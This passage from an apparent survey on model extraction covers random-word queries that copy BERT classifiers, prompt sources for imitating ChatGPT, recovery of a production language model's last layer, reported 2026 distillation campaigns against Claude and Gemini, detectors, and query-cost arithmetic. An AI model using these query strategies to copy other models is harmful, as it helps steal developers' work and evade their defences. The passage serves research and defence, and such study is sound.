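| QANet without GloVe | 70.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

BERT scored 11.5 points lower with random, nonsensical queries than with real questions. QANet without GloVe scored 27.4 points lower, even though it could learn the task from real questions.

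The comparison between BERT and QANet changes the architecture as well as the pretraining, so training BERT from random weights would have been a cleaner test. Comparing QANet with and without GloVe comes closer to that, because the architecture stays the same. Adding GloVe raised the score by 12.7 points with random queries, 9.0 with real questions and 4.9 with Wikipedia queries. GloVe captures only which words are related, so even this limited information helped a lot when the queries had no grammar.

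A stronger surrogate can also make up for not matching the victim. Against a victim built on the smaller of BERT's two sizes, a surrogate built on the larger size reached 76.3% on MNLI, compared with 75.7% for one built on the smaller. XLNet also copied a BERT victim better than BERT did.

### Why random words help more than random pixels

A random sentence still contains real words, and the classifier's output depends partly on their meanings. Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up a score for each word. A random sentence containing "dreadful" tends to get a lower total than one without it, and after enough sentences the surrogate can learn that word's score. If the average query has 20 words, 67,349 queries contain about 1.35 million words, so each of the 10,000 words in the vocabulary appears about 135 times.

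A pretrained surrogate needs fewer examples because it starts with similar numbers for "dreadful" and "awful", so what it learns about one also changes how it treats the other. Its pretraining also covered grammar and context, so it can apply what it learns from nonsensical sentences to ordinary ones. The same advantages should apply to BERT, although it does far more than add up word scores.

A single pixel doesn't carry meaning the way a word does, and random pixels almost never form the shapes and textures that image classifiers respond to. Noise has still worked on some simple tasks. Krishna and colleagues cite an attack that used random black and white pixels to copy small networks that recognize handwritten characters.

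*How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?* (Krishna and Papernot, 2020) suggested a closer image equivalent of random words. An attacker could cut small patches from photographs and combine them at random. The patches would contain real edges and textures even if the whole picture made no sense. Krishna and Papernot didn't try this, but it would test whether the difference between text and images comes from the building blocks of the queries.

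The experiments support parts of the explanation. QANet's results show that pretraining helps, and the SQuAD results show that natural word frequencies help. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* found that random letters worked much worse than random words on MNLI. But none of them varied both the queries and the pretraining in the same way for text and images, so they don't show how much each contributes to the difference.

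### Repeating the attack on other language models

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, repeated the random-word attack on MNLI with a newer language model, RoBERTa. Their victim was 90.6% accurate and returned only hard labels. With about 392,000 random queries, a surrogate also built on the large version of RoBERTa reached 84.3%, which was 6.3 points below the victim. The gap in the original attack on BERT was 9.5 points. The surrogate's starting model again made a large difference, as one built on the smaller RoBERTa reached only 74.8%.

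They then used a surrogate that started from XLM-R, a model pretrained on about 100 languages. They sent the victim only random English words, but the surrogate could also do the task in other languages. On a translated version of the test, it scored 77.0% in English, 71.5% in French, 67.6% in Chinese and 60.3% in Urdu. In 14 of 15 languages, it beat an older kind of network trained on real examples. The victim's answers couldn't have taught the surrogate French or Chinese, so that knowledge must have come from its pretraining.

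When Keskar and colleagues drew the words for their random queries from research papers about COVID-19 instead of Wikipedia, the XLM-R surrogate fell from 78.6% to chance. Common words in the new vocabulary included "RNA", "respiratory" and "influenza". The researchers conclude that random queries still have to resemble the victim's subject matter. However, they don't report which labels the victim gave these queries. If it gave nearly all of them the same label, the surrogate would have had little to learn from, whatever the queries were about.

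The researchers also investigated why nonsense works. They used RoBERTa to convert 1,000 random queries and 1,000 real examples into lists of numbers, then measured the distance from each to the nearest MNLI training example. The two sets of distances overlapped, and the researchers suggest that pretrained models have trouble telling real text from gibberish.

Nonsense resembles real text closely enough to train a surrogate, but the victim model's internal activations still differ for the two. Krishna and colleagues trained a detector on the activations of their MNLI victim, and it separated random queries from real examples with 99.1% accuracy. Random and real text can be about equally far from the training data and still differ in ways that a trained detector can use.

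### Real text from a related subject

Attackers can easily find real text on roughly the right subject. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) attacked four BERT classifiers with Amazon reviews or news articles. Two rated the sentiment of reviews, one sorted news stories by topic and one sorted blog posts by topic.

| Queries | Trustpilot reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Blog topics |
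|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim itself | 85.5% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Amazon reviews, 1× | 85.3% | 94.1% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| News articles, 1× | 84.2% | 91.1% | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Amazon reviews, 5× | 85.8% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| News articles, 5× | 85.5% | 93.1% | 92.3% | 87.6% |

Review and news queries each worked better against classifiers trained on the same kind of text, but mismatched queries still produced fairly good copies. Copies of the blog classifier lost the most accuracy, perhaps because neither source was close to its subject or because 1× was only 7,098 queries.

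He et al. also used these surrogates for further attacks, choosing the words where a typo would do the most damage. With the surrogates from 1× queries, the victim model misclassified between 35.5% and 64.9% of the altered texts.

### When the attacker has only a few hundred queries

Random words are much less useful at small query budgets. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, attacked BERT classifiers with between 120 and 960 queries and hard labels. They mention in a footnote that random words did not work well, without giving figures. This fits the earlier word count, since 200 random queries of 20 words each would leave out about two thirds of a 10,000-word vocabulary.

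Random Wikipedia sentences had the different problem of imbalanced labels. Few of them resemble hate speech, for example, so a hate-speech classifier gave almost all of them the same label, with a ratio between the two labels as high as 30 to 1.

Dai and colleagues chose sentences more carefully. They used a public sentence-pair model to check whether each Wikipedia sentence supported a statement such as "This is a movie review", and kept those with a probability of at least 95%. Then they grouped the kept sentences by similarity, with one group for each query they could send, and sent the most typical sentence from each group. This method requires the attacker to know the victim's task but not to have any of the victim's data.

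The table shows test agreement, averaged over ten runs. The "most uncertain" column uses Pal and colleagues' active-learning rule, which picks the sentences the current surrogate is least certain about.

| Victim | Queries | Random Wikipedia sentences | Most uncertain | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| SST2 | 201 | 67.8% | 74.1% | 82.5% |
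| SST2 | 536 | 78.6% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | 120 | 53.4% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | 320 | 63.2% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| News topics | 360 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| News topics | 960 | 82.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

With 191 random sentences, the hate-speech surrogate scored 45.2% in every run, which suggests it gave every text the same label. Careful selection helped least with news, probably because many Wikipedia sentences already resemble news.

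### Newer models

Experiments with BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, all early pretrained language models, directly support the random-word result. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, published in March 2026, still cites only the original BERT experiments for random text queries. These results don't show whether random words would also copy a classifier built on a much larger current language model. A stronger pretrained surrogate should help the attacker, as it did with XLNet and RoBERTa, but a victim that can reject meaningless requests would give the attacker much less useful information, as the SQuAD 2.0 victim did.

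Security researchers still use the older attacks to test defences. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests a detector on queries from several attacks, including the BERT and MeaeQ attacks. The detector compares batches of 1,500 queries with ordinary traffic. For every attack tested, it flagged all the batches that came entirely from an attacker, and it wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches. When only 5% of a batch came from an attacker, it flagged 59.0% of batches, and the Wikipedia-based queries from the BERT attack were among the hardest to detect.

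An attacker can now also ask a language model to write film reviews or sentence pairs for the victim to label. These queries would have normal grammar and suitable vocabulary, so they should avoid the main weaknesses of random words. They would still need to cover all the victim's classes, since even Wikipedia sentences made poor MNLI queries when the attacker paired them at random.

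## Where do the queries come from when the victim writes text?

An attacker gets far more information per query from a model that writes text than from a classifier. One token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, compared with 3.3 for a hard label with ten classes. An answer of 500 tokens could carry up to 7,800 bits. Real text carries much less because it is predictable, but the attacker can still train the surrogate to predict each token of the victim's answer from the text before it.

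However, all 500 tokens belong to one answer, usually about one subject. An essay on tax law won't help a surrogate write computer programs. The attacker still has to choose the inputs, which are called prompts when the victim is a language model.

The attacker's goal is usually different too. Someone copying a chatbot mostly wants particular skills, such as programming, and doesn't much need a surrogate that agrees with the victim on every prompt. Agreement is also hard to define because the victim can answer the same prompt in two different ways. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) compared pairs of answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT. When one answer contained a list, the other did too only 83% of the time, and the two shared only about half their words. Attackers therefore usually test the surrogate on the skill they want, for example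 by checking whether its programs work.

### Three sources of prompts

The first source is real conversations. Gudibande and colleagues collected about 50,000 dialogues from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. They added about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. These are natural queries, and they cost nothing because other people had already sent them and posted the answers.

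The conversations were also varied. On a measure of shared word sequences, prompts were on average only 8% similar to their closest match in the collection, compared with 61% in an existing collection of instructions of about the same size. But an attacker who relies on other people's chats can't control what they asked about. About 31% of these prompts asked for a piece of writing and 16% involved programming.

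An attacker can also have a language model write new prompts from a few examples, a method known as Self-Instruct after a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues. Gudibande and colleagues started with ten short factual questions and their answers. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of these pairs, chosen at random, and asked for similar but distinct ones. After removing duplicates, they had 6,000 new pairs. ChatGPT, the victim, had therefore written the queries as well as the answers.

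These prompts are closest to augmented queries, although a new question may share no words with the examples used to generate it. As with other augmented queries, the seed set can limit their variety. There are only 252 ways to choose five pairs from ten, so most of the variety must come from randomness in the model's writing. All ten original questions were about entertainment or sport, such as who sang a particular song or when the first Harry Potter film came out.

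A third option, a form of active learning, is to look for prompts that the surrogate handles badly. With programming problems, the attacker can do this without querying the victim, by running the surrogate's programs on test cases. The attacker then sends the victim only the problems the surrogate failed. If the surrogate already solves 700 of 1,000 problems, this saves 700 queries. The attacker can then ask a language model for more problems like the failed ones.

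Gudibande and colleagues suggest that active learning might make imitation more effective, but they didn't try it. They also think that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it gained in pretraining. If a surrogate fails a question because it never learned the fact, training it on the victim's answer may teach it to guess. Targeting the surrogate's weaknesses is therefore probably safer for skills such as programming than for factual knowledge.

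### Why the prompts have to cover the task

Gudibande and colleagues trained their surrogates from public language models, versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The results initially looked excellent, as crowd workers rated about 70% of a surrogate's answers to 255 prompts as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On standard tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, however, surrogates trained on the real conversations did no better than the original models, and sometimes did worse. The table shows how often the LLaMA models gave exactly the right answer on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31%.

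| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT answers | 17% | 20% |
| Real conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 generated questions | 22% | 27% |

The generated questions closed 5 points of the smaller model's 14-point gap with ChatGPT and 7 points of the larger model's 11-point gap. The real conversations lowered both models' scores, though there were more than ten times as many. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying a specific behaviour is much more feasible than copying everything ChatGPT can do, and that the surrogate improves mainly on tasks that the prompts cover well.

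The difference in factual knowledge may be smaller than the difference in these scores. The generated answers were only a few words long, as the test requires. A surrogate trained on long, chatty answers could give the right name but lose the point by putting it in a full sentence. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge a tension between the conversational training data and the tests. A test that accepted any answer containing the right name or date would better measure what the surrogates had learned.

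The crowd workers' ratings were high because the surrogates had learned ChatGPT's style. A surrogate can learn the victim's style from nearly any varied set of prompts because every answer shows it, whereas a particular fact appears only in answers about that fact. On prompts where ChatGPT wrote a list, LLaMA also wrote one 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. That was almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered the same prompts a second time. In one example, a surrogate answered a technical question about machine learning with a tidy overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

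The surrogates also gave less toxic answers as the amount of training data grew, because they learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests.

Starting from a larger model improved test scores more than adding conversations did, much as a stronger pretrained surrogate helped attackers copy text classifiers. This study is now mainly of historical interest because its largest surrogate had 13 billion parameters and it tested only direct training on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande and colleagues expected imitation to work much better for a group whose own base model was as good as the victim's.

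### When almost any prompt will do

The choice of prompts matters much less to an attacker who wants the model's last layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. This revealed the models' hidden sizes, 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden size of OpenAI's later gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

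The hidden size, d, is how many numbers the model uses to represent the text so far when it chooses the next token. Call this list of numbers h. The last layer is a table of weights W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and it computes a score for every token:

z = Wh

These scores are the logits from which the model computes its probabilities. As in DFME, an attacker who sees all the probabilities can recover the logits, apart from a constant added to every score in the same answer.

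Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden size of 2, and the attacker has recovered the exact scores for three prompts:

| Prompt | cat | dog | fish | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The third row is one third of the sum of the first two, so it adds nothing new. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two rows, because h contains only two numbers. The attacker learns from this that the hidden size is 2. The columns show how the last layer relates the tokens. The score for "fish" is always the sum of the scores for "cat" and "dog", and the score for "bird" is twice the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog".

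By the same reasoning, at most 2,048 of babbage's lists of scores can be independent, however large the vocabulary is. The prompts can be about anything as long as they are varied enough to produce that many independent lists, so random strings of words should work about as well as real questions. Random inputs also work for equation-solving attacks on logistic regression.

The attacker recovers W only up to certain symmetries. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W with WA and h with A⁻¹h leaves every score unchanged, because (WA)(A⁻¹h) = Wh. The attacker therefore can't tell from the scores alone which version the victim uses.

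The last layer can't write text by itself, because it needs h, which the earlier layers compute from the prompt. To copy those layers' behaviour, an attacker would still need prompts that cover it. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies whether queries can efficiently recover an entire model if it has a suitable low-rank structure as a whole, meaning that a few underlying patterns generate a much larger table of probabilities. Hidden Markov models, an early type of language model, have this structure.

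### The campaigns that companies reported in 2026

In 2026, several AI companies accused others of training models on their models' answers on a very large scale, which they call a distillation attack. Distillation is also an ordinary technique that companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. The figures are the accusers' own claims, and some of the accused firms are their competitors.

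Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Google's language model Gemini. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, which Google took as a sign that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google didn't name the attackers. It says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that OpenAI, in a memo to Congress, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying American models.

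Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave more detailed figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting a combined total of over 16 million exchanges. A larger accusation followed in June, when Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba in a letter seen by Reuters and reported in Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The letter went to two US senators, Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* lists the targeted skills as software development, reasoning and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions.

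Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic also attributed over 12 million exchanges in 14 days to DeepSeek.

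| Accused company | When | Exchanges with Claude | Reported target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
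| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Software development, reasoning, agentic tasks |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Step-by-step reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million | Answers to its own customers' questions |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

Three US agencies made similar accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that six Chinese firms have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The skills it lists include legal work and writing for DeepSeek, software engineering and mathematics for Moonshot, and customer-service dialogue for Alibaba. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities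 from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies accuse Z.AI, another of the six, of using billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop reasoning.

Some of the agencies' dates conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. They also link that copying to the training of R1, which DeepSeek released in early 2025. These conflicts make the details less reliable, but they don't show that the main accusation is wrong.

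The agencies call distillation the core of these firms' development strategy, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had called imitation a false promise. Both claims can be true, because the accused firms already had strong models and could collect far more data. Anthropic's February statement doesn't give the length of the exchanges, but at 1,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek would total 150 million tokens, matching the largest training set of 2023. The 151 million exchanges it later attributed to Alibaba would total about a thousand times as many tokens.

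However, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a surrogate improved. Measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without Claude's answers, and Anthropic's February statement includes no such comparison.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99%, by the company's own estimate. A 99% cut to a campaign of 151 million exchanges would leave about 1.5 million, which could still be a lot for an attacker who wants one narrow skill.

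### How the prompts differed from ordinary use

Many of the prompts that Anthropic describes would look harmless individually. Its example tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Such prompts stood out because variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow skill. In the largest campaign attributed to Alibaba, according to Exame, the accounts shared a single fixed prompt that asked for the model's reasoning. The attackers presumably combined it with many different problems, since the surrogate would have learned very little from the same question alone.

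Some prompts collected grades or new training tasks rather than answers to copy. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well. Anthropic doesn't say whose answers Claude graded. If they came from DeepSeek's own model, each grade would show where that model was weak, so the queries would have adapted to the surrogate as it improved. Anthropic also says that attackers used Claude to write tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning.

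Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also took prompts from their own customers, sending live conversations to Claude and using its answers as training data. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information. Exame reports that Moonshot's customers saw Claude's answers but thought they were using Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, and that Anthropic didn't know whether Moonshot had told them.

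Customer conversations are natural queries that reflect what kinds of help a chatbot's users ask for and how often. They also have no repeated template that could reveal the attack. But many everyday requests are easy, and a strong surrogate may already answer them well. An attacker who mainly wants to improve a surrogate's programming or mathematics would probably gain more per query from difficult problems.

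## How much of the success comes from data the attacker already has?

A company that runs its own chatbot has plenty of realistic prompts before it queries a rival's model. Many published attacks also assume that the attacker starts with realistic data. Oliynyk and colleagues list 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and about a third of them let the attacker use images from the victim's own dataset.

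In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Avital Shafran and colleagues argue that in-distribution data affects the result more than how the attacker chooses queries. If so, many attackers save less than they seem to, because they still have to collect the data and the victim only labels it. Nicolas Papernot, a co-author, had also worked on Jacobian-based augmentation and the random-word attack on BERT, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field.

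### Boundaries where there are no data

Shafran and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear classifier. If a straight line separates two classes, two points on the line determine it. They then add boundaries outside the region containing the real data, and the number of points needed to copy the classifier rises from 2 to 6 and then to 10. At two points per line, that would be one, three and five lines.

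The extra lines never change an answer that an ordinary customer sees. An attacker with real data can therefore ignore them and still needs only two points, but one without real data has to find all five lines because they can't tell which one matters.

The numbers in this example are small because it has only two dimensions. Fixing one flat boundary among images of 784 pixels takes 784 points, and fixing five takes 3,920. A large network can have far more than five boundaries in regions that contain no real images.

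Nobody adds such boundaries to an ordinary classifier on purpose, but chance in training still determines much of how it behaves on inputs unlike its training data. This is why Jagielski and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST surrogates, which differed only in their random seeds, disagreed so often on random images. An attacker who copies the victim's answers to random images is therefore partly copying chance results of the victim's training.

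### How often does a random input resemble the data?

Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of being in-distribution for CIFAR-10 and a 0.01% chance for MNLI, the sentence-pair task. At the CIFAR-10 rate, 20 million random images would include about two in-distribution ones.

However, these estimates depend heavily on the softmax temperature, a setting that controls how concentrated a network's output probabilities are. The low figures come from a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 1, the estimates rise to 45% for MNLI and 59% for CIFAR-10, so nearly 12 million of the 20 million random images would be in-distribution.

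For images, 59% is wrong, because random pixels almost never look like a photograph of a cat or a truck. This is clear without a detector, and the exact figure of 0.00001% adds little.

The text estimate is harder to judge. Keskar and colleagues found that random MNLI queries and real examples lay at overlapping distances from the training data in RoBERTa's representations, so the 45% figure may partly reflect how a language model treats nonsense. Krishna and colleagues copied an MNLI classifier to 76.3% accuracy with 392,702 nonsense queries. If the lower figure of 0.01% holds for those queries, only about 39 were in-distribution, and a surrogate can hardly have learned the task from 39 sentence pairs. Their queries may have been more realistic than a typical random input, since the second sentence copied most of the first. But if the lower figure is even roughly right, the surrogate learned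 mainly from out-of-distribution queries.

### A victim with a second model inside

Shafran and colleagues built an instrumented victim to measure how much attacks depend on in-distribution queries. It checks whether each query is in-distribution, then answers with the ordinary classifier if it is and with a second model if it isn't. The attacker sees a single service and doesn't know which model answered.

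This does on a larger scale what the extra lines do in the linear example. The victim behaves as usual on inputs from the real task and differently on other inputs. An attacker who sends only out-of-distribution queries copies that different behaviour, which is useless for the real task.

They tested this on images and text with different shares of in-distribution data, and re-ran Knockoff Nets, the attack that copies classifiers by querying them with unrelated photographs. They conclude that access to in-distribution data outweighs the other factors they studied, including how the attacker chooses queries.

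Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. An attacker can copy an ordinary bird classifier with unrelated photographs because the classifier uses the same features for lamp posts as for herons. The instrumented victim is designed not to share features in this way, so the experiment can't show how much an attacker learns from unrelated photographs when a victim does. It shows that a victim *could* behave this way, and that an attacker without in-distribution data would then have no protection against it.

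The instrumented victim is also less accurate than the original, which would be a drawback for an operator who wanted to use the idea as a defence. The likely reason is that its detector sometimes sends genuine inputs to the wrong model. If the ordinary classifier is right on 95% of genuine images, the second model is right on 10%, and the detector misdirects one genuine image in twenty, accuracy falls to about 91%. Atli and colleagues had a similar problem with their filter for unrelated photographs, which worked well for traffic signs but badly for everyday objects.

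### The same comparison on ordinary victims

Oliynyk and colleagues test the main claim more fairly, because their three CIFAR-10 victims had no second model. They compared real CIFAR-10 images, images from the related CINIC-10 collection, and images from a diffusion model. The surrogate was always a pretrained ResNet-18, and the victims returned hard labels.

Against one victim, 10,000 randomly chosen queries gave the following test agreement:

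| Source of the queries | Test agreement |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% |
| CINIC-10 | 84.7% |
| Generated images | 73.4% |
| Generated images, chosen by active learning | 78.6% |

Active learning added about 5 points of agreement, and switching from generated images to CIFAR-10 added nearly 18. Across all three victims and all five query budgets, CIFAR-10 images beat generated ones by 13 to 25 points, while the selection rules tested on generated images changed agreement by −3.8 to +5.6 points.

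This supports Shafran and colleagues without relying on an artificial victim. However, it covers only one small classification task, and the selection results in this comparison are for generated images alone. A good selection rule might achieve more with a better pool of images.

Other experiments suggest that the rule for choosing queries can matter a great deal if the pool contains a few relevant inputs among many irrelevant ones. Orekondy and colleagues' adaptive policy helped most when the pool contained the victim's own bird photographs among millions of others, and Dai and colleagues got a much better copy of a hate-speech classifier by choosing Wikipedia sentences carefully. Both methods worked largely by finding inputs that resembled the victim's data, so a good rule often helps because it finds in-distribution data that the attacker already had without knowing it.

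Real data also let the attacker check whether the attack worked. Oliynyk and colleagues used 1,000 queries to train surrogates on generated images. These surrogates scored 93% to 96% on other generated images, but only 66% to 67% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who could test only on generated images would have greatly overestimated them.

### Fifty thousand images and 250 queries

An attacker can also use real data that they never send to the victim. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Their attacker had every image in the victim's training set but none of the labels, and could query the victim for the labels of between 250 and 4,000 of those images.

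They used MixMatch, in which the surrogate predicts labels for the unlabelled images and trains on those predictions along with the victim's outputs. MixMatch also alters the images during training and discourages the surrogate from fitting individual examples too closely. This works if similar images usually belong to the same class, because a few labels can then determine the class of many similar images.

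The table compares MixMatch with surrogates that trained only on the images the victim had labelled. The figures are accuracies on test images.

| Victim | Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (97.4% accurate) | Labelled images only | 79.3% | 89.5% | 94.3% |
| House numbers | MixMatch | 95.8% | 96.9% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (95.8% accurate) | Labelled images only | 53.4% | 73.5% | 86.5% |
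| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.0% | 90.6% | 93.3% |

For both victims, MixMatch with 250 queries beat ordinary training with 4,000. On CIFAR-10, the unlabelled images added almost 35 points at the smallest query budget.

DFME, the attack that trains a generator to find disagreements, and MixMatch were tested against CIFAR-10 victims of nearly the same accuracy. DFME reached 88.1% with 20 million queries and no real images. MixMatch came within 0.1 points of that with 250 queries, 80,000 times fewer, but its attacker started with 50,000 real images. Query count alone would make MixMatch look far better because it leaves out the data the attacker already had.

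The victim also seems to have contributed only labels here. A classifier this accurate would give nearly all of its own training images their true class, and so would a person. At ten seconds an image, someone could label 250 photographs of cats, ships and trucks in under an hour. An attacker who already has a simple classifier's training images therefore has little reason to attack it.

### Is the victim only a labeller?

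Jagielski and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the victim's contribution from that of the unlabelled data. The victim was the classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and the attacker had the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. ImageNet comes with human labels, so the researchers could train the same surrogate on either the human labels or the victim's.

In one version, the attacker used labels for only a tenth of the photographs. The surrogate could also learn from the rest through a rotation task, in which it predicts whether an image is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This task needs no labels from others because the attacker turns the images and so knows the correct answers. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose true class is among the surrogate's top five guesses out of 1,000 classes.

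| Labels for a tenth of ImageNet | Labelled photographs only | With the rotation task on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own labels | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| The victim's probabilities | 84.8% | 86.2% |

The victim's answers added 1.3 points over the human labels, and the unlabelled photographs added 1.6 points without any queries. Together they added 2.7 points. For a smaller surrogate, the victim's answers still helped, but the rotation task made little difference.

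The victim was slightly better than a human labeller. A probability for every class contains more information than a single class name, and a model trained on a billion pictures may have learned information that ImageNet's labels leave out.

Very little of that knowledge reached the surrogate, though. Trained on the victim's answers for all 1.3 million photographs, it scored 94.3%, compared with 93.7% when trained on human labels. The victim scored 97.2%, so its answers closed about a sixth of the gap left by human labels. The surrogate's architecture differed from the victim's, which may have kept it from closing the rest.

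Two results from earlier attacks are harder to reconcile with the idea that the victim only supplies labels. On Correia-Silva and colleagues' object task, a surrogate trained on the victim's hard labels did better than one trained on the true labels for the same images. Orekondy and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to copy a model that grades eye disease in retinal scans. A human annotator could not have replaced that victim, because a photograph of a pizza, for example, has no correct grade of eye disease. The surrogate could only have learned from how that particular victim responded to such photographs.

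The claim seems right for attackers who send in-distribution data and mostly want accuracy. It's much weaker for attackers who send unrelated images, and it doesn't really apply to attackers who want fidelity, because they need the victim's answers even where a human label would be more accurate.

### When do queries cost less than labels?

An attacker who wants a cheap model has to compare the price of queries with the price of labelling data some other way. Shafran and colleagues work through a case in which the labels would cost $2,400. The highest price per query at which the attack still saves money is $2,400 divided by the number of queries:

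- For 20 million synthesized queries, it is $0.00012.
- For 3,000 in-distribution queries, it is $0.80.

Prices from earlier attacks show what this means in practice:

| Where the price comes from | Price per query | 20 million queries | 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's emotion service (Correia-Silva and colleagues) | $0.0001 | $2,000 | $0.30 |
| Estimate by Yuan and colleagues | $0.00025 | $5,000 | $0.75 |
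| Sentiment attack (Krishna and colleagues) | $0.0009 | $18,500 | $2.78 |
| Face service (Orekondy and colleagues) | $0.001 | $20,000 | $3.00 |

The attack with synthesized queries costs more than the labels at three of the four prices. At the lowest price, it saves $400, which could easily be spent on computing. The attack with in-distribution queries costs almost nothing at any of the four prices.

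However, this comparison leaves out the cost of collecting data, since the $2,400 pays only for labels. Someone training a model honestly and an attacker who sends 3,000 in-distribution queries both need the data too, but an attacker with a generator doesn't. If collecting the data would cost another $10,000, avoiding that cost as well raises the generator attack's break-even price from $0.00012 to $0.00062 per query. The attack would then save money at the two lowest prices in the table, not counting the cost of computing.

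The limit of $0.80 is also too high if 3,000 labels are enough, because an attacker could pay people for just those labels instead of the whole dataset. If the $2,400 covers 50,000 labels, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, each one costs 4.8 cents and 3,000 cost $144. Querying the victim is then cheaper only if it charges less than 4.8 cents per label. All the services in the table charge well under that, but the attacker can save at most $144.

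### Cheap data and expensive labels

For some tasks, such as grading medical scans, the labels are the valuable part of the data because they take a specialist to produce. If a specialist charges $5 a scan, the owner of a medical model would have paid $15,000 for 3,000 labels. An attacker who already has scans could get the same number of labels from the model for $300 at ten cents a query, so the attack can be worthwhile even if the victim supplies only labels. This makes medical models a plausible target. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2024) studies how vulnerable they are.

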